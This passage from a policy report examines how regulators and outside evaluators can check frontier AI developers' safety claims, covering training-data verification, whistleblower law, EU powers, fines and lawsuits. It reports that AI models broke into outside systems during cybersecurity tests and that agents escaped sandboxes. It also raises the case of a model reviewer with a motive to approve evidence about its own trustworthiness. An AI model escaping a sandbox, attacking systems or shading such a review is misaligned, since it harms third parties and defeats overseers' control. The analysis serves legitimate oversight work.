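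| METR's November review | The internal report, other internal data and staff interviews | The same, for automated research | Non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company made redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff | Whether the monitoring has flaws | Sensitive information, and the fact that anything is missing |

A law could combine the best of these terms. The checker would have the access METR had in November, and the regulator would receive an unredacted copy of the report. The company could redact secrets but not block publication, and the checker could always disclose whether a conclusion depended on missing material. The checker would also return a few months later to test the fixes.

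### How much a few people can check

In the autumn, Anthropic gave a team of six from METR the same access as its own employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice, though he still preferred six people to none.

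The volume of material supports his objection. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity for similar cases. Six people working full time would need more than 600 years to read them all at a minute each. They would have to rely on samples and on AI tools, which also miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. The company found a fourth only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts.

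That discovery is good evidence that outside checks are useful, even when a small team does them. A company that has to gather its evidence for someone else may notice what it overlooked.

Anthropic has also tried using an AI model as a reviewer. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that an instance of Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, with access to confidential documents, source code and many internal messages. It finished in 24 minutes and found no statement that it thought the authors knew was false. But it objected that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported, because a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed several times.

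No human could read so much so quickly, and the criticism was specific enough for Anthropic's staff to check. But the model was reviewing evidence about whether models like itself are trustworthy, and a misaligned model could have a reason to approve the report. An auditor should therefore use AI to find passages worth examining and leave the conclusions to people.

### Testing whether a model trained on a document

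A checker could test a claim about training data by examining the finished model. Models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not trained on. A membership inference test uses this difference to estimate whether a document was in the training data.

Tests that guess whether a document was in the training data work poorly on large language models. Researchers often measure these tests by the chance that they score a document from the training data higher than one from outside it, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that existing tests barely beat random guessing in most settings. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method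 that needs much more computation because it involves training many comparison models, but the result still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

At 0.7, a test might catch 30% of the documents that a developer used while wrongly flagging 10% of those it didn't. Suppose a developer trained on 100 papers from a list of 10,000 hazardous ones. The test would flag about 30 of those 100, along with 990 papers the developer never used, so a regulator couldn't accuse anyone on that evidence.

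The same weak test works much better on a whole collection. In a collection of 1,000 papers, it would flag about 300 if the developer had used them all and about 100 if the developer had used none, a difference too large to be due to chance. The checker would need a comparison group of papers from the same period and on the same subjects. Duan and colleagues found that some apparently successful tests had only detected a difference in dates between the two groups of documents.

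### Rerunning parts of the training

A developer that cooperates can provide much stronger evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "proof-of-training-data", a procedure that lets a developer show which data produced a given set of model weights.

The developer would commit in advance to the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. During training it would save regular snapshots of the weights. Afterwards it would give a checker the data, the code and the snapshots. The checker would pick a few stretches of the training, rerun each from its starting snapshot with the listed data, and check whether the resulting weights matched the next snapshot. If the developer had secretly added or left out data in one of those stretches, the weights should differ.

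The cost depends on how much of the training the checker reruns. If a training run cost $500 million and were divided into 1,000 stretches, rerunning 20 of them would cost about $10 million. If 100 of the stretches contained undeclared data, the checker would have an 88% chance of picking at least one of them, but the chance would be only 2% if a single stretch did.

The method is therefore good at catching a developer that lied about a large part of its data, but poor at catching a few poisoned documents. Even a checker that picks the right stretch of training might miss 250 documents. Computers that train large models don't produce exactly the same weights twice, so the checker has to accept small differences, and the change caused by the documents might be too small to stand out. The experiments also used models far smaller than today's. Developers would also have to let a checker handle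 their most valuable secrets.

### Why omissions are harder to find

An inspector could instead search the data on the developer's computers. This is the best way to find hazardous papers or known abuse images in the files, but it doesn't prove that the model trained on those files, because the developer could hand over a clean copy. To confirm that the model came from those files, the inspector would need to compare them with hashes the developer had submitted before training, and rerun a few stretches of the training.

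Confirming that a developer used a dataset on its list is easier than confirming that the list is complete. The checker has the documents in a listed dataset and can test the model on them. But a checker working only from the model would have to test every document that might be missing from the list. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* makes the same distinction and notes that checking for completeness is very difficult unless the checker already knows what to look for.

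Suppose a developer declares 40 datasets but used 41. A checker with only the model could confirm most of the 40, but the missing one might be anything from a pirate library to a hospital's records. If someone suggested the pirate library, the checker could test the model for a thousand of its books. Rerunning parts of the training could reveal undeclared data without such a suggestion, but only in the parts that the checker picked. The reruns would also have to cover fine-tuning, since a developer could prove that its pre-training was clean and then add the missing dataset during fine-tuning.

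Some facts leave no trace in a model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what a vendor paid its labellers. The paper suggests that pressure to check claims about them may have to come from consumers, data workers and vendors who know that a company's report is false.

### Employees who know what is missing

An employee who knows that a developer left a dataset out of its report can save a regulator months of testing. But speaking up could end the employee's career, so the laws protect some disclosures.

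| Law | Who has protection | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk staff, about serious dangers | The Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues |
| California's SB 53 and general labour law | All California-based employees, about violations of law | Government and law enforcement agencies, and certain colleagues |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Risk staff, about serious dangers | The Attorney General, the emergency agency, federal authorities and certain colleagues |
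| Illinois Whistleblower Act, as amended | Employees who disclose a violation of SB 315 in good faith | Not specified, so possibly the press |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees whose contracts fall under EU law | The authorities, including the AI Office through an online tool |

Illinois's whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, a year before its audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). METR says that any employee in California may report violations such as false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires developers to let risk staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and to bring those reports to its leaders' attention. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised not to retaliate against whistleblowers and to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year.

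A dispute at OpenAI shows where these protections may not apply. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

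The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. But SB 53's special protection for risk staff covers reports to officials and to certain colleagues, and METR is neither. It might not protect an employee who warned an outside evaluator about a serious danger, though it would protect one who sent the same warning to the Attorney General.

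A law that requires outside checks should protect staff who answer evaluators' questions truthfully. Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, so the law could let them withhold a short list of items, such as the model weights, unless the regulator approves access. It should not let companies decide case by case which warnings are too sensitive to share.

Legal protection also does little for someone who has decided to leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned that same autumn. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes part of his resignation statement, in which he said that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that people needed to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the companies' culture. thezvi thinks rules and laws matter too, but argues that they will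 fail without a strong safety culture because determined people can always get round them. This is a good argument against relying on written reports alone. But a regulator can't inspect a culture directly, and protecting people who disagree is one of the few ways the law can influence it.

### What the EU can now do

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had much stronger investigative powers than any US state. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model and its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a risk.

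The European Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and if necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, refuse access to a model, or answer a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Fines for such answers matter most for checking reports, because the Commission can impose them without showing that the model was dangerous.

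The Office first used its investigative powers in late August, when it sent requests to more than 30 companies about missing training-data summaries. These were the easiest violations to find, since anyone can see that a summary is missing. The Office will find it harder to judge whether a 200-page risk assessment from a leading developer is honest.

### What a violation costs

Under SB 53, California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or breaking its own framework. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in worldwide annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

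| | SB 53, one violation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $300 million |
| Share of yearly revenue | 0.01% | 3% |
| Time to earn that much revenue | 53 minutes | 11 days |

Suppose a safety test promised in the developer's framework would delay a release by a week and cost $20 million in lost sales. A company that cared only about money would skip the test in California even if it were certain to be fined. In the EU, it would run the test if it thought it had more than about a 7% chance of being fined the maximum $300 million, because 7% of that is $21 million.

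Real companies also care about their reputations and losing customers, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. California could narrow the gap by counting each missing test or false statement as a separate violation, though it would need 300 violations to reach the EU's figure. Illinois sets a separate penalty for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that only the Attorney General and the emergency agency can enforce the law, so members of the public can't sue under it.

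Very large developers may fear an order to withdraw a model more than a fine. If the developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it from one model in the EU, withdrawing that model there for six months would lose it about $1 billion. But the order would also hurt every business that had built a product on the model, so a regulator would hesitate to issue one over a late or incomplete report.

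A fixed fine would be much harder on dataset vendors than on large developers. If a law applied California's $1 million maximum to a labelling firm with $20 million in revenue, the fine would be 5% of its revenue, or 500 times the share that the large developer would pay. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to commercial vendors. A volunteer project with no revenue would owe nothing under that rule, so an order to take down a faulty dataset makes more sense in its case.

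### Suing after harm

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The court has not yet ruled on that claim.

The lawsuit could avoid several weaknesses in SB 53. The break-in may not have met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and Cal OES has no power to make a developer answer follow-up questions. In a lawsuit, the state can generally demand internal documents and question staff under oath. If the case gets that far, California may learn whether OpenAI's engineers had warned that the sandbox was weak. OpenAI would not have had to include such warnings in an incident report.

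But a lawsuit over harm can start only after something has gone wrong, and it may take years. The two sides could also settle and keep much of the evidence confidential. As with negligence claims generally, a lawsuit would be little use after a catastrophe that cost more than the company owned. It works best for an incident like this one, which was serious enough to investigate and small enough for the company to pay for.

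The need to prove that harm was foreseeable also gives companies a reason to write less down. If OpenAI had told the state in June that its agents sometimes got out of their sandboxes, California could use that report as evidence that the company should have expected the attack. A company that never tested its sandboxes would leave less evidence, although a court could still find that a careful company would have tested them. A law that requires the tests removes this advantage, because skipping them is itself a violation.

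### Penalties and candid reports

Large fines can also give a company a reason to hide violations. Suppose a developer discovers that it broke a safety rule. If it reports the violation, it pays a fine R. If it says nothing, it pays a fine H only if it is caught, which happens with probability p. A company that cares only about money will report if R < p × H.

If the fine is $300 million whether a company reports a violation or is caught hiding it, and the chance of being caught, p, is 10%, hiding the violation costs $30 million on average and reporting it costs $300 million. Doubling both fines would still leave hiding cheaper. To encourage reporting, the state has to fine reported violations much less or make hidden ones easier to discover. If the fine for a reported violation were $10 million, reporting would be cheaper. Audits and whistleblowers raise p, which also lets the state keep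 a higher fine for reported violations.

If confessing reduces the fine, a company could deliberately skip a $20 million test, confess, and pay only $10 million. The reduced fine should therefore apply only to unplanned violations, and only if the company fixes the problem and gives up any money it saved.

Honest mistakes need different treatment. Clubic describes a fault that switched off Anthropic's filters for biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The fault lasted eleven months and affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic discovered it after publishing its February risk report and disclosed it in August. The company re-examined the exchanges and found no clearly worrying misuse, but raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

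Anthropic could have sincerely believed in February that those filters were working. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is sensible, because a company that expected a fine for every error in an old report would have a reason not to look for them. But courts should be strict about what counts as reasonable. Sending a few banned requests through the contractors' platform each month would probably have revealed the fault long before February.

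Fines may also be making companies promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin said that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy, and that the new document contained nothing binding on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

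Companies need to be able to change a test that turns out to be useless. But if a company keeps one document for the state and a stricter one for itself, the state can enforce only the weaker promises. A regulator should at least be able to compare the two and require the company to explain each difference in public.
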